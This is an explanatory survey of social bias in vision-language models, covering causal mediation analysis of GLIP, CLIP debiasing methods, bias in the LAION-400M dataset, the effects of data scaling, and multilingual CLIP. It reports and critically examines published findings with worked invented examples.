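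GLIP scored 1.434 on COCO, with 66 objects, and 0.763 on PASCAL. These totals are not directly comparable because each is a sum over objects, and COCO has more of them. The average difference per object was about 2.2 percentage points on COCO and 3.8 on PASCAL. GLIP tended to report nonexistent furniture and pets more often in photographs of women, and nonexistent vehicles more often in photographs of men.

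To estimate how much of this could be due to chance, Weng and colleagues randomly split the photographs of men in half and compared the halves, then did the same with the photographs of women.

| Comparison | COCO | PASCAL |
|---|---|---|
| Men with women | 1.434 | 0.763 |
| Two random halves of the men | 0.278 | 0.341 |
| Two random halves of the women | 0.359 | 0.381 |

The gender split scored four to five times as high as the random splits on COCO, but only about twice as high on PASCAL. The random halves probably exaggerate the chance differences somewhat, because they contain fewer photographs than the full groups. Still, the PASCAL results deserve less confidence than the COCO results. The gender labels in both datasets come from words in the captions, so they include the annotators' guesses.

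### Direct and indirect effects

Weng and colleagues traced the bias through GLIP with causal mediation analysis, a method for studying how a treatment produces its effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues introduced the method to the study of language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). Their example is a drug that gives some patients headaches, which those patients treat with aspirin. The drug affects the patients' health directly and also indirectly through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a medical trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but researchers can run the same input through a neural network repeatedly and change any part of the calculation.

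In one of Vig and colleagues' examples, a language model continuing "The nurse said that" gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replace "nurse" with "man", the ratio rises to 13.1. To find out how much of the change passes through a neuron, they keep "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it had for "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they put "man" in the sentence but keep the neuron at its value for "nurse".

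The same definitions work for GLIP. Let B(input, mediator) be the bias score, with the input and the mediator each in either their original or their changed state:

total effect = B(original, original) − B(changed, changed)

direct effect = B(original, original) − B(changed, original)

indirect effect = B(original, original) − B(original, changed)

Weng and colleagues changed the image by masking the pixels of any person in it, and changed the text by replacing "man" or "woman" with "person". Their mediators were attention heads, the parts of a network that combine information from different positions in its input. They began with the heads in the first layer, then added those in later layers.

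| Dataset | Original bias | People masked in the image | Gender words neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 1.434 | 0.967 (32.57% lower) | 1.212 (15.48% lower) |
| PASCAL | 0.763 | 0.664 (12.98% lower) | 0.720 (5.64% lower) |

On COCO, masking people in the images reduced the score from 1.434 to 0.967, or by 32.57%. Neutralising the gender words in the text reduced it from 1.434 to 1.212, or by 15.48%. The image effect was 2.1 times the text effect on COCO and 2.3 times on PASCAL.

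These are total effects, measured by changing the input. When Weng and colleagues left the photograph unchanged and altered only the attention heads in the image encoder, the effect was about 53% as large as that of masking. This indirect effect grew as they included more layers, while the direct effect shrank.

They repeated the analysis in the fusion layers. Setting the attention heads there to their values for the masked picture lowered the COCO score by up to 0.260, or 18.13%. Setting them to their values for the neutral text lowered it by up to 0.189, or 13.18%. The corresponding reductions on PASCAL were 10.80% and 0.53%. The image side again had the larger effect, but on COCO the ratio was 1.4 to 1, smaller than at the input.

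Weng and colleagues also conclude that the image encoder contributes more to the bias than the fusion layers do, but their COCO figures don't clearly support this. The reduction of 0.260 in the fusion layers is 55.7% of masking's total effect of 0.467, slightly more than the image encoder's 53%. The percentages can total more than 100% because the same information passes through the image encoder and then the fusion layers.

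Finally, they changed the attention heads in both encoders at once. This reduced the bias more than changing either encoder alone, so the two modalities push the bias in the same direction. But the combined reduction was smaller than the sum of the separate ones, possibly because the two effects overlap. For example, if GLIP reports a nonexistent handbag only when the picture and the text both suggest a woman, removing either clue prevents the error, and the same error is counted in both separate reductions. The 32.57% and 15.48% figures are therefore not the image's and the text's separate shares of the bias.

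### Why the comparison favours the image side

Masking a person in an image is a much broader change than replacing "woman" with "person" in the text. Along with gender, it removes clothes, posture and anything in front of the body, all of which can cause a detector to report objects that aren't there. Suppose masking halves the false positive rate for handbags, from 2% to 1% in pictures of men and from 7% to 3.5% in pictures of women. The difference falls from 5 percentage points to 2.5, so the handbag's contribution to the bias score halves, but a false handbag is still 3.5 times as likely in a picture of a woman.

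Covering part of a picture can also change a bias score when the covered part has nothing to do with gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, 2025) reports that masking 10% of the objects in pictures shifted the measured bias of one CLIP model by an average of 16.6%, and that of the chat assistant LLaVA-OneVision by 20.1%. These figures come from different models and tests than GLIP's 32.57%, so they cannot simply be subtracted from it. A useful control would mask an equally large area away from the person. Comparing counterfactual pairs of pictures, with a man and a woman in the same pose, clothes and setting, would be better still.

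The text could contribute little in the GLIP study because it was a list of object names, and the example in the paper contains no gender words. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that using such simple text probably reduced the text's measured effect. A caption or a question gives a model far more language. In the VL-BERT study, changing one word in a short caption made "purse" much more or less likely.

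GLIP is also a single detector from 2022, and the balance between image-side and text-side bias can differ between models. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with PaliGemma2, a newer model that generates text. They retrained either the image side or the text side while keeping the rest of the model frozen, and treated the side whose retraining reduced bias more as the more biased one. They retrained on captioned photographs of celebrities whose faces went against gender stereotypes in features such as smiling, glasses and apparent age.

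They then tested how accurately the models identified the gender of people at work, in pictures with one or two people. The gender gap is the difference between accuracy for men and accuracy for women.

| Model | Part retrained | Gap, one person | Accuracy, one person | Gap, two people | Accuracy, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 0.06 | 94% | 0.30 | 56% |
| CLIP | Text side | 0.05 | 94% | 0.17 | 57% |
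| CLIP | Image side | 0.00 | 97% | 0.08 | 58% |
| CLIP | Both | 0.00 | 97% | 0.07 | 63% |
| PaliGemma2 | None | 0.33 | 63% | 0.45 | 68% |
| PaliGemma2 | Text side | 0.01 | 99% | 0.07 | 75% |
| PaliGemma2 | Image side | 0.03 | 40% | 0.18 | 56% |
| PaliGemma2 | Both | 0.01 | 97% | 0.10 | 81% |

Retraining the image side worked better for CLIP, and retraining the text side worked better for PaliGemma2. But the gap alone can be misleading. Retraining PaliGemma2's image side almost closed the gap in pictures of one person, but only because the model became similarly bad at identifying men and women, with an accuracy of 40%, which is worse than guessing. Another method Kavuri and colleagues tried damaged CLIP so badly that its gaps mean little.

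The results do not prove that CLIP's bias started in the images or PaliGemma2's in the text. PaliGemma2's text side has 2.5 billion parameters and its image side has 0.5 billion, so retraining the text side changes far more of the model, which Kavuri and colleagues suggest as an explanation. A change on one side can also compensate for a fault on the other. In CLIP, for example, moving the text embedding for "nurse" can offset skewed image embeddings. The best place to correct a bias may therefore not be its source. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation in one chat assistant (r = 0.33) between a layer's influence on the answer and how much the bias fell when that layer was weakened.

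### Debiasing one encoder

Weng and colleagues try to reduce gender bias in GLIP by averaging features across genders. For text, they swap "man" and "woman" in a copy of the input and average the features of the two versions. For images, a small network finds faces and another classifies their gender. The system then pastes a stock face of the opposite gender over each one and averages the features of the original and altered images.

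| GLIP version | Bias, COCO | Bias, PASCAL | Detection accuracy, COCO | Detection accuracy, LVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.434 | 0.763 | 46.6 | 17.6 |
| Text features averaged | 1.322 (7.8% lower) | 0.754 (1.2% lower) | 46.6 | 17.6 |
| Image features averaged | 1.118 (22.0% lower) | 0.694 (9.0% lower) | 46.2 | 17.3 |

The accuracy figures are average precision, a standard score for object detectors. LVIS is another detection dataset. Averaging the image features lowered accuracy slightly. Averaging the text features did not lower it, possibly because the standard lists of object names contain no gender words to swap, in which case the method would leave the text input unchanged.

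This is a somewhat fairer comparison of the two sides than masking the whole person, since it leaves the body and the surroundings in place. The image side still has a much larger effect on bias than the text side. The remedy left more than three-quarters of the COCO bias in place, and it depends on visible faces and a classifier that recognises only two genders. The stock faces also have an age and a skin colour, so averaging may change these as well as gender.

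Weak evidence suggests that the remedy does not transfer well to chat assistants. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ViD*, tried it on three assistants and three datasets while testing a method of their own. In all nine combinations, the assistants scored lower with the remedy than without it. The results table describes lower scores as more biased, but the paper's formula gives 0 for a correct gender and 1 for a wrong one, which would make lower scores better.

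### Why debiasing both sides can work better

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, argue that removing bias unequally from images and text makes them harder to match. As an invented example, suppose embeddings have two entries, one for gender and one for occupation. A photograph of a female nurse and the text "a photo of a female nurse" both have the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 1. If a developer removes gender only from the text and rescales its embedding to length 1, that embedding becomes (0, 1) and the similarity falls to 0.8. A worse description that scores 0.9 would now rank higher. If the developer removes gender from both sides, both embeddings become (0, 1) and the similarity is 1 again.

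Images and text may not contain the same bias. Zhang and colleagues applied standard association tests to CLIP's embeddings. The image embeddings linked men with careers and women with family, while the clearest biases in the text embeddings involved race and the association of gender with science. The gender-science associations in images and text pointed in opposite directions, although the image result was small and not statistically significant. Weng and colleagues found that the image and text biases were aligned in GLIP, so whether they match may depend on the model and on which bias researchers test.

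Zhang and colleagues' method adds a small module to a frozen CLIP model. The module estimates the part of each embedding that carries the bias, and it is trained to produce similar estimates for matching images and texts. The method then subtracts these estimates from the image and text embeddings. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two earlier methods, Biased-prompts and CLIP-clip. Biased-prompts changes only the text embeddings. CLIP-clip finds the entries in the image embeddings that reveal most about gender and deletes the same entries from both the image and text embeddings.

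The bias measure is MaxSkew, which shows how over-represented the most favoured group is in search results. If men and women should each make up half the results, a MaxSkew of 0.218 means the favoured group makes up about 62%, and 0.080 means about 54%. The table shows the gender results for one size of CLIP, ViT-B/16.

| Method | What it changes | MaxSkew on FairFace | ImageNet accuracy | Correct caption in the top five | Correct picture in the top five |
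|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Nothing | 0.218 | 68.31% | 96.4% | 85.5% |
| Biased-prompts | Text | 0.161 | 65.07% | 94.3% | 86.1% |
| CLIP-clip | Both, same entries | 0.103 | 68.00% | 95.4% | 83.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | Both, after aligning the biases | 0.080 | 68.05% | 96.6% | 84.3% |

The text-only method reduced the skew least and lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, by more than three percentage points. On UTKFace, another set of face photographs, it raised the skew from 0.114 to 0.179. With the largest CLIP model tested, however, its accuracy loss was only 0.4 points. CLIP-clip, which treats both images and text, also lowered accuracy, by 3.8 points with a different CLIP model, ViT-B/32.

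Removing the alignment step from Zhang and colleagues' method tests the explanation more directly. For gender, this made little difference. Accuracy fell from 68.05% to 67.84%, and skew rose from 0.080 to 0.095. The effect was larger for race. The method reduced the original skew of 0.528 to 0.353 with alignment, but only to 0.492 without it. Aligning the two sides can therefore make debiasing more effective, but mismatched biases probably explain only a small part of the text-only method's loss of accuracy.

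The improvement also depended on the type of photograph. The module was trained on pictures of faces, and on full-body photographs the gender skew fell only from 0.478 to 0.446.

Treating both sides has become common. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, list eleven earlier methods, eight of which debias both images and text. They also point out a cost of removing gender completely, which is that users sometimes ask for it, for example by requesting a picture of a woman. Their own method therefore removes only part of the gender information. It balances two quantities:

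leakage = the size of the gender component that remains

loss = 1 − cosine similarity between the new and original embeddings

The method finds the embedding that minimizes the larger of two numbers, leakage and loss. For the invented embedding (0.6, 0.8), complete removal gives a leakage of 0 and a loss of 0.2. The compromise, about (0.13, 0.99), gives a leakage and a loss of about 0.13 each.

Lian and colleagues prove that debiasing cannot change the similarity between an image and a text by more than √(2 × image loss) + √(2 × text loss). In the invented example, applying the compromise to both sides gives a limit of about 1.02, even though the similarity doesn't change. The guarantee is therefore weak when gender makes up a large part of an embedding, and more useful when the method has little to remove.

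## LAION-400M: from web captions to biased models

OpenAI tested CLIP for social biases when it introduced the model. Radford and colleagues reported the results in the original paper, and Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) presented them separately in *Evaluating CLIP*. The tests included the face-labelling one described earlier and another on photographs of politicians. Outsiders could not find out which pictures and captions had produced the associations these tests found, because OpenAI kept CLIP's training data private. Later researchers looked for the answer in LAION-400M, a public collection of similar size.

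### OpenAI's 2021 audit

Agarwal and colleagues required CLIP to choose one of 21 labels for each of 10,000 photographs from FairFace. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender. Three were crime-related ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

| FairFace race label | Crime-related label chosen | Non-human label chosen |
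|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Black faces received non-human labels almost twice as often as those of any other group, but white and Indian faces received crime-related labels most often. Men received these crime-related labels more often than women, at 16.5% compared with 9.8%.

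The high rate for white faces may arise because the other labels fit them badly, rather than because CLIP links them most closely to crime. When a model has to choose from a list, it can pick "criminal" because the other labels match even less well. Web captions may rarely describe anyone as white, just as the COCO annotators rarely did, so the correct label for a white man could be a weak match for his picture. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the effect of adding the label "child", mentioned earlier. Among people aged 10 to 19, the share with a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Among people in their thirties, whom the new label doesn't describe, it went from 13.9% to 13.4%.

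The test on politicians matched photographs of members of the US Congress against 300 occupations. This time CLIP returned every label whose probability passed a cut-off, so a picture could have several labels. At a cut-off of 4%, the top labels for both genders were sensible, such as "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A developer who sets a high cut-off would not see these associations, although they are still in the embeddings.

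### Labelling 200 million people

LAION-400M contains about 400 million pictures from the web, each with its alt text, the description a website's author adds for people who cannot see the picture. Developers have used it to train open versions of CLIP. Its makers discarded every pair to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a cosine similarity below 0.3, so the dataset reflects CLIP's own associations as well as the content of the web.

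In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) made the first count of men and women across the whole dataset. They used automatic labels on the 376 million image-text pairs that were still online when they downloaded it.

1. An object detector drew a box around every person it found, 276.8 million in all. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.
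2. Three chat assistants labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". The researchers kept 100,000 boxes on which the assistants agreed. For "mixed", which was rare, they sometimes accepted two votes out of three.
3. They used these boxes to train a gender classifier, starting from a SigLIP model, and ran it on all the boxes.
4. They built a second classifier for seven categories of race or ethnicity in much the same way. For its training pictures, they also required the alt text to contain a related word, such as the name of a country.

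The gender classifier matched the assistants' labels 97.2% of the time, but this counts only pictures on which the assistants agreed, which are presumably easier. It scored 95% and 90% on two datasets with human labels. Two people also checked 648 pictures. The classifier never labeled someone a man when they chose "woman", or the reverse, but it sometimes assigned a gender when they chose "unclear", for instance by relying on clothing when most of the person was hidden.

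Race was much harder to label. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.638 between the classifier and the annotators and only 0.654 between the two annotators. A better classifier would not help much, since people themselves disagree about what race they see.

Men made up about 42% of the boxes and women 35%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Girrbach and colleagues think this imbalance explains why CLIP treats men as the default. It probably contributes, but six men for every five women is a modest imbalance compared with the 85.5% of random images that one SigLIP model matched to "men". White people accounted for about 28% of the boxes, four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half the boxes showed no clear sign of race.

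### Crime words and whole-picture captions

The researchers then collected every picture whose alt text contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in it with those in the dataset as a whole:

relative change = (group's share of pictures with crime words / group's usual share) − 1

| Group | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
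| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These changes are relative to each group's usual share, so they can be large for a small group. If Middle Eastern people appeared in 2% of all pictures, a 206% increase would bring them to about 6% of the pictures with crime words.

Along with "thief" and "terrorist", the word list includes "arrest", "warrant", "prosecution" and "battery". A picture can therefore count because it shows a police officer, a lawyer or a victim, or possibly because it advertises phone batteries. The figures show who appears next to crime words, which is a weaker finding than who gets described as a criminal.

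For a model trained on these pairs, though, the difference may not matter much. CLIP turns each caption into one embedding and each picture into another, and nothing in its training indicates which person a word refers to. If the invented caption "Sister of murder suspect arrives at court" accompanied a photograph of the sister alone, training would move the embedding of a text about murder closer to that of a picture of a woman. If her brother were also in the photograph, the same words would accompany both a man and a woman and would do little to associate murder with either gender. Only 17% of the pictures with people in LAION-400M show both men and women, so the words in a caption usually become associated with one gender, whoever they describe.

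Captions were also more negative for some groups. Girrbach and colleagues scored the sentiment of the alt text. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% were negative when the picture showed men and 21% when it showed women. The highest share was 40%, for pictures of Middle Eastern people.

They say that the crime-word counts confirm earlier findings, including the 2021 audit. This is true for gender, since CLIP gave crime-related labels to men more often, but not for race. White people appear with crime words less often than expected in LAION-400M, yet white faces had the highest rate of crime-related labels in the audit. This mismatch does not refute the idea that captions shape the model, because OpenAI's training data may differ from LAION-400M and the choice of labels may have distorted the audit. But the counts cannot explain the audit's racial pattern.

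### From the data to the model

Gender was a better test, because most words occur with enough men and women to give a usable ratio. Girrbach and colleagues asked whether the words that appear with women in the data are also the words a trained model associates with women. They took 3,710 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", from two existing lists and compared three numbers for each word.

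To calculate the figure for the data, the researchers found every caption containing a given word, kept those whose picture showed only women or only men, and took the proportion showing women. They left out words with fewer than 100 occurrences.

For CLIP, they used models trained on LAION-400M and compared the word's text embedding with pictures of women and of men:

association = (average similarity with women − average similarity with men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

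In the invented nurse example from the beginning, the gap between the women's and men's averages was 0.18. The standard deviation of the four similarities is about 0.13, so the association is 0.18 / 0.13, or about 1.4. Dividing by the standard deviation makes words comparable, because some words have similar scores for every picture and others have scores that vary widely.

The researchers gave the prompt "A picture of a …" to Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. They kept only pictures with exactly one person whose gender a chat assistant could label. They collected 100 of these per word from each version, 742,000 in total, but stopped after 500 attempts if a word did not produce enough. They then calculated the share showing women. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger dataset by the same makers, so comparing them with LAION-400M means assuming that words and genders go together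 in much the same way in both datasets.

The researchers then fitted a straight line to predict a model's bias from the bias in the data and calculated R², the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for.

| Model | Pictures used to test it | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | From LAION-400M | 0.71 |
| CLIP | From two other collections, Phase and CausalFaces | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Its own output | 0.64 |
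| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Its own output | 0.63 |

The CLIP figures are for one model and the longer word list, but the pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models. The fit was weaker for the shorter list, probably because it contains more adjectives and other general words that often appear in captions not about people. Curved lines fitted only one to three percentage points better than straight ones.

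### What "60 to 70%" means

Girrbach and colleagues summarise their result as co-occurrence in the data predicting 60% to 70% of gender bias in these models. This figure is an R², so it measures how much of the variation in bias co-occurrence explains, not how much of the bias comes from the data. An invented example with four words shows the difference.

| Word | Women's share in the data | CLIP's association with women | The line's prediction |
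|---|---|---|---|
| plumber | 20% | −0.80 | −0.66 |
| lawyer | 40% | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| singer | 60% | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| nurse | 80% | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The line roughly fits plumbers and nurses but not lawyers and singers. Its squared errors add up to 0.39. If we ignored the data and guessed the average association, 0, for every word, they would add up to 1.36. R² is 1 − 0.39 / 1.36 = 0.71, so using the data removes 71% of the squared error.

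R² measures how well the data predicts which words lean more towards women or men, relative to each other. It does not measure how strong the bias is, whether the model amplifies it, or how much would remain after balancing the data. If a different model had associations twice as strong for all four words, it would be twice as biased, but R² would still be 0.71. R² would also stay the same if every word shifted towards men by the same amount.

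The other 30% to 40% does not measure what the model adds, either. Some of it may come indirectly from the data, because a word can become associated with a gender through other words that often accompany it, even if its own pictures are balanced. This test misses such links because it counts only direct co-occurrence. Some of the remainder is probably noise, since a share based on little more than 100 captions is imprecise.

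A correlation also cannot prove that the counts caused the bias, and the method itself could raise the correlation. The classifier that counted men and women began as a SigLIP model, a dual encoder like CLIP. If both models associate suits with men, a word that often accompanies suits will look male in the data and in CLIP, even when the person is hidden. One of the assistants that helped create the labels also labelled the Stable Diffusion pictures. The human check found no confusion between men and women, so this effect is probably small, but it might partly explain why CLIP's R² was highest on pictures from LAION-400M.

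Retraining a model on different data gives stronger evidence of cause. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced the training data, CLIP's biases changed, although the links between gender and occupation changed slowly. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman (2024) trained CLIP-style models on the full LAION-400M and on a version without pictures that were close in meaning to others. Removing these near-duplicates made some biases stronger and others weaker. Changing how the duplicates were chosen gave fairer results in nearly all the cases studied. The training data clearly affects bias, and even a change that seems unrelated to gender or race can strengthen or weaken it.

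The same test for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. The best-known finding of the 2021 audit, the non-human labels for Black faces, therefore still has no explanation from the data.

### More data

LAION made it possible to check whether a model's faults shrink as its training data grows, as developers often expect. After releasing the first 400 million pairs, it released LAION-2B-en, which has about 2.3 billion pairs of images and English text. It also lowered the similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.28, which let in pairs that matched less well.

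In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech detector on samples of 3.2 million alt-text captions from the smaller set and 12.8 million from the larger. The share it rated hateful, targeted or aggressive was nearly 12% higher in the larger set. They also found that a large CLIP model trained on the larger set was much more likely to label Black faces "criminal" than the same model trained on the smaller one.

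In a follow-up that added smaller models, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues tested 14 trained models on photographs of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender. Everyone in the photographs had a neutral expression and wore the same grey T-shirt. The models chose between "human being" and the seven crime-related and non-human labels from the 2021 audit. In the large model, ViT-L-14, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 12% to 77% with the larger dataset. In ViT-B-16, a smaller model, it fell by 31 percentage points. The Mozilla Foundation, announcing the study in *Scaling Generative AI Datasets Disproportionately Scales Racist Outputs* (2024), presented the increase as a general effect of larger datasets.

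Even for the large model, the figure for "criminal" shows only part of the change, because the other labels changed too. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Group | "Criminal", 400M pairs | "Criminal", 2B pairs | Change in "suspicious person" | Change in "human being" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12.4% | 77.4% | −65 | +1 |
| Latino men | 1.9% | 71.2% | −75 | +6 |
| White men | 8.1% | 61.3% | −52 | −2 |
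| Asian men | 0.0% | 28.9% | −79 | +50 |
| Black women | 21.2% | 41.4% | −5 | −15 |
| Latina women | 3.6% | 39.3% | +5 | −41 |
| White women | 2.2% | 23.3% | +34 | −56 |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 7.0% | −18 | +11 |

A drop in the label "suspicious person" offset nearly all of the increase in Black men labelled "criminal". If we add the crime-related labels together, as Agarwal and colleagues did, the total for Black men barely changed. It rose most for white women, by about 55 points, and fell by about 50 for Asian men. "Criminal" is arguably the worse label, and the model trained on more data still applied it to Black men more than to anyone else. But the results are much more mixed than a general rise in the criminalisation of Black and Latino men.

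The contrast between large and small models is also fragile because it depends on a single large design, and the models differed in how many images they processed at once during training as well as in their data. Birhane and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers, saying that a different choice of labels or models could easily reverse them. In a preliminary check, they found that the "criminal" scores were highly correlated with the ratio of face width to height and with cheekbone prominence. If this holds up, the model's labels partly follow the old pseudoscience of reading character from facial features.

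### Larger models and better filters

A much larger comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026), tested 194 public dual encoders trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Only one of its two bias tests involves people. In that test, models classify celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset by whether the person's hair is blonde. Blonde men are rare in CelebA, and a model that associates blonde hair with women will do badly on them. In the other test, UrbanCars, models identify the type of car in pictures where the background and a nearby object may both be misleading, such as a picture of a pickup truck on a city street.

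The researchers scored each model by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on whichever group it handles worst. In CelebA, that group was usually blond men. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by size, or by amount of training data, matched their ranking by score. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they had no relationship.

| | Ordinary accuracy (ImageNet) | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, UrbanCars |
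|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models also tend to have more training data and other advantages, so Sarridis and colleagues looked at 26 comparisons in which only the model's size changed. Moving to the larger model raised ordinary accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on average, but lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The CelebA effect is too small and inconsistent to show that larger models are worse on images of people, but there is no sign that they are better.

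More training data seems to improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, though this measure partly reflects general competence. Models trained on 13 million unfiltered pairs averaged 44% on the worst CelebA group, and those trained on 12.8 billion averaged 82%. Over the same range, ordinary accuracy rose from 4% to 75%. A model that barely recognises anything will also fail on blonde men, and it can get better at classifying them without losing any of its associations between gender and hair colour.

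Tests of associations are less encouraging. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion examples. The extra data narrowed the differences in accuracy between groups, but did not reduce the models' tendency to match random pictures to "male" or their links between gender and occupation. This makes sense if the web repeats the same patterns at every scale, because ten times as many pictures would give a model more examples of rare groups, helping it recognise them, but leave the ratio of female to male nurses about the same. More data can also teach models subtler prejudices. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied people's snap judgements of character from faces and found that models trained on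 larger datasets reproduced them more closely.

The source of the training data may matter more than its size. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION with the same objective. They concluded that the data source was the main factor in both how biased the models were and how well remedies worked. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly 131 CLIP models associated different groups with pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. The choice of dataset predicted these associations better than any other factor, while the model's design made little difference.

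These studies disagree about filtering, however. Sarridis and colleagues recommend curated data and report a gain of up to 25 percentage points. That gain was on UrbanCars, where the average was 78.7% with a filtered dataset and 54.1% with an unfiltered one of similar size. On CelebA, the only test with people in it, the averages were 78.0% and 77.7%. Ghate and colleagues found that datasets filtered to improve performance tended to produce more biased models, especially when a neural network did the filtering. Such filters use another model to keep pairs whose text and image match well, and stereotyped pairs may match very well.

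Ghate and colleagues' results also need careful interpretation, because their tests include harmless associations. The more accurate models had stronger links between flowers and pleasantness, and between weapons and unpleasantness. For gender, the researchers expected to find the stereotype that women are more pleasant than men, but more accurate models tended to favour men more.

Filtering can also remove one harm and leave another. *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of selecting training pairs, repeated OpenAI's face test on its best models. These models gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of the faces in any group, compared with 14.4% of Black faces for CLIP in 2021. But the models trained on its filtered data, in which the project had blurred people's faces, classified 20.7% of the Black men in FairFace as women.

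## Multilingual CLIP: how the language of the query changes the bias

OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, but many people search for pictures in other languages, so Immich, an app for managing personal photo collections, offers several multilingual dual encoders. In these models, a photograph has the same embedding whether the query is in English or Turkish, so if a model's bias changes with the language, the change must come from the text side. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested four such models in ten languages. They concluded that multilingual models have more gender bias than English-only ones and that some carry English stereotypes into other languages, but their figures support only part of this conclusion.

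### Adding languages to an English model

The usual method keeps CLIP's image encoder and replaces or retrains its text encoder. The developers of M-CLIP, one of the four models, did this without using any pictures. They translated English captions into 68 languages by machine, then trained a new text encoder to copy CLIP's embedding of each English original:

error = (distance between the new embedding of the translation and CLIP's embedding of the original)²

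A perfect copy would reproduce every English association. In the earlier invented nurse example, the text "a photo of a nurse" had the embedding (3, 4), and its similarity was 0.18 higher with women's portraits than with men's. If the Turkish translation also gets (3, 4), the gap is still 0.18. But a slightly inaccurate copy can reverse the association. If the translation gets (4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, its similarity averages 0.80 with the women's portraits and 0.87 with the men's.

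Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Assessing Multilingual Fairness in Pre-trained Multimodal Representations*, proved a limit on such changes. When two text embeddings are close together, their similarities with any picture differ by at most roughly the distance between them divided by the length of the original embedding. In the example, the limit is 1.41 / 5 = 0.28, and no portrait's score changes by more than 0.20. But the limit applies to each picture separately, so the gap between two groups can change by up to twice the limit. Two languages can therefore be well aligned and still differ in bias.

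The four models learned their languages in different ways.

| Model | Text encoder | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| M-CLIP | XLM-R, a multilingual language model | Captions translated into 68 languages, no pictures |
| NLLB-CLIP | The encoder from Meta's NLLB translation system | 106,000 pictures, captions translated into 201 languages |
| CAPIVARA-CLIP | OpenCLIP's text encoder plus small trainable modules called adapters | Pictures with machine-written captions, translated into Portuguese, Hindi and Xhosa |
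| SigLIP 2 | Trained from scratch along with the image encoder | 10 billion web pictures, captions in 109 languages |

Al Sahili and colleagues describe NLLB-CLIP and SigLIP 2 as having a shared encoder. The same weights process every language and are trained to match text with images, so an adjustment for the English word "nurse" can also change how the model represents its Turkish equivalent. They describe M-CLIP and CAPIVARA-CLIP as loosely coupled, because M-CLIP's text encoder was trained without images and CAPIVARA-CLIP's training updates only its adapters. The distinction is imprecise, since M-CLIP also uses one set of weights for all its languages.

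### Grammatical gender

The German word for "doctor" has a masculine form, *Doktor*, and a feminine form, *Doktorin*. By convention, German speakers use *Doktor* both for a man and for a doctor whose gender is unknown. Turkish uses *doktor* for all doctors, and its pronoun *o* means both "he" and "she". A Turkish query can therefore leave gender open, while a German query for *Doktor* could mean any doctor or only male ones. If captions containing *Doktor* mostly accompany pictures of men, the results will favour men, partly because of German grammar and not only because of a stereotype about doctors.

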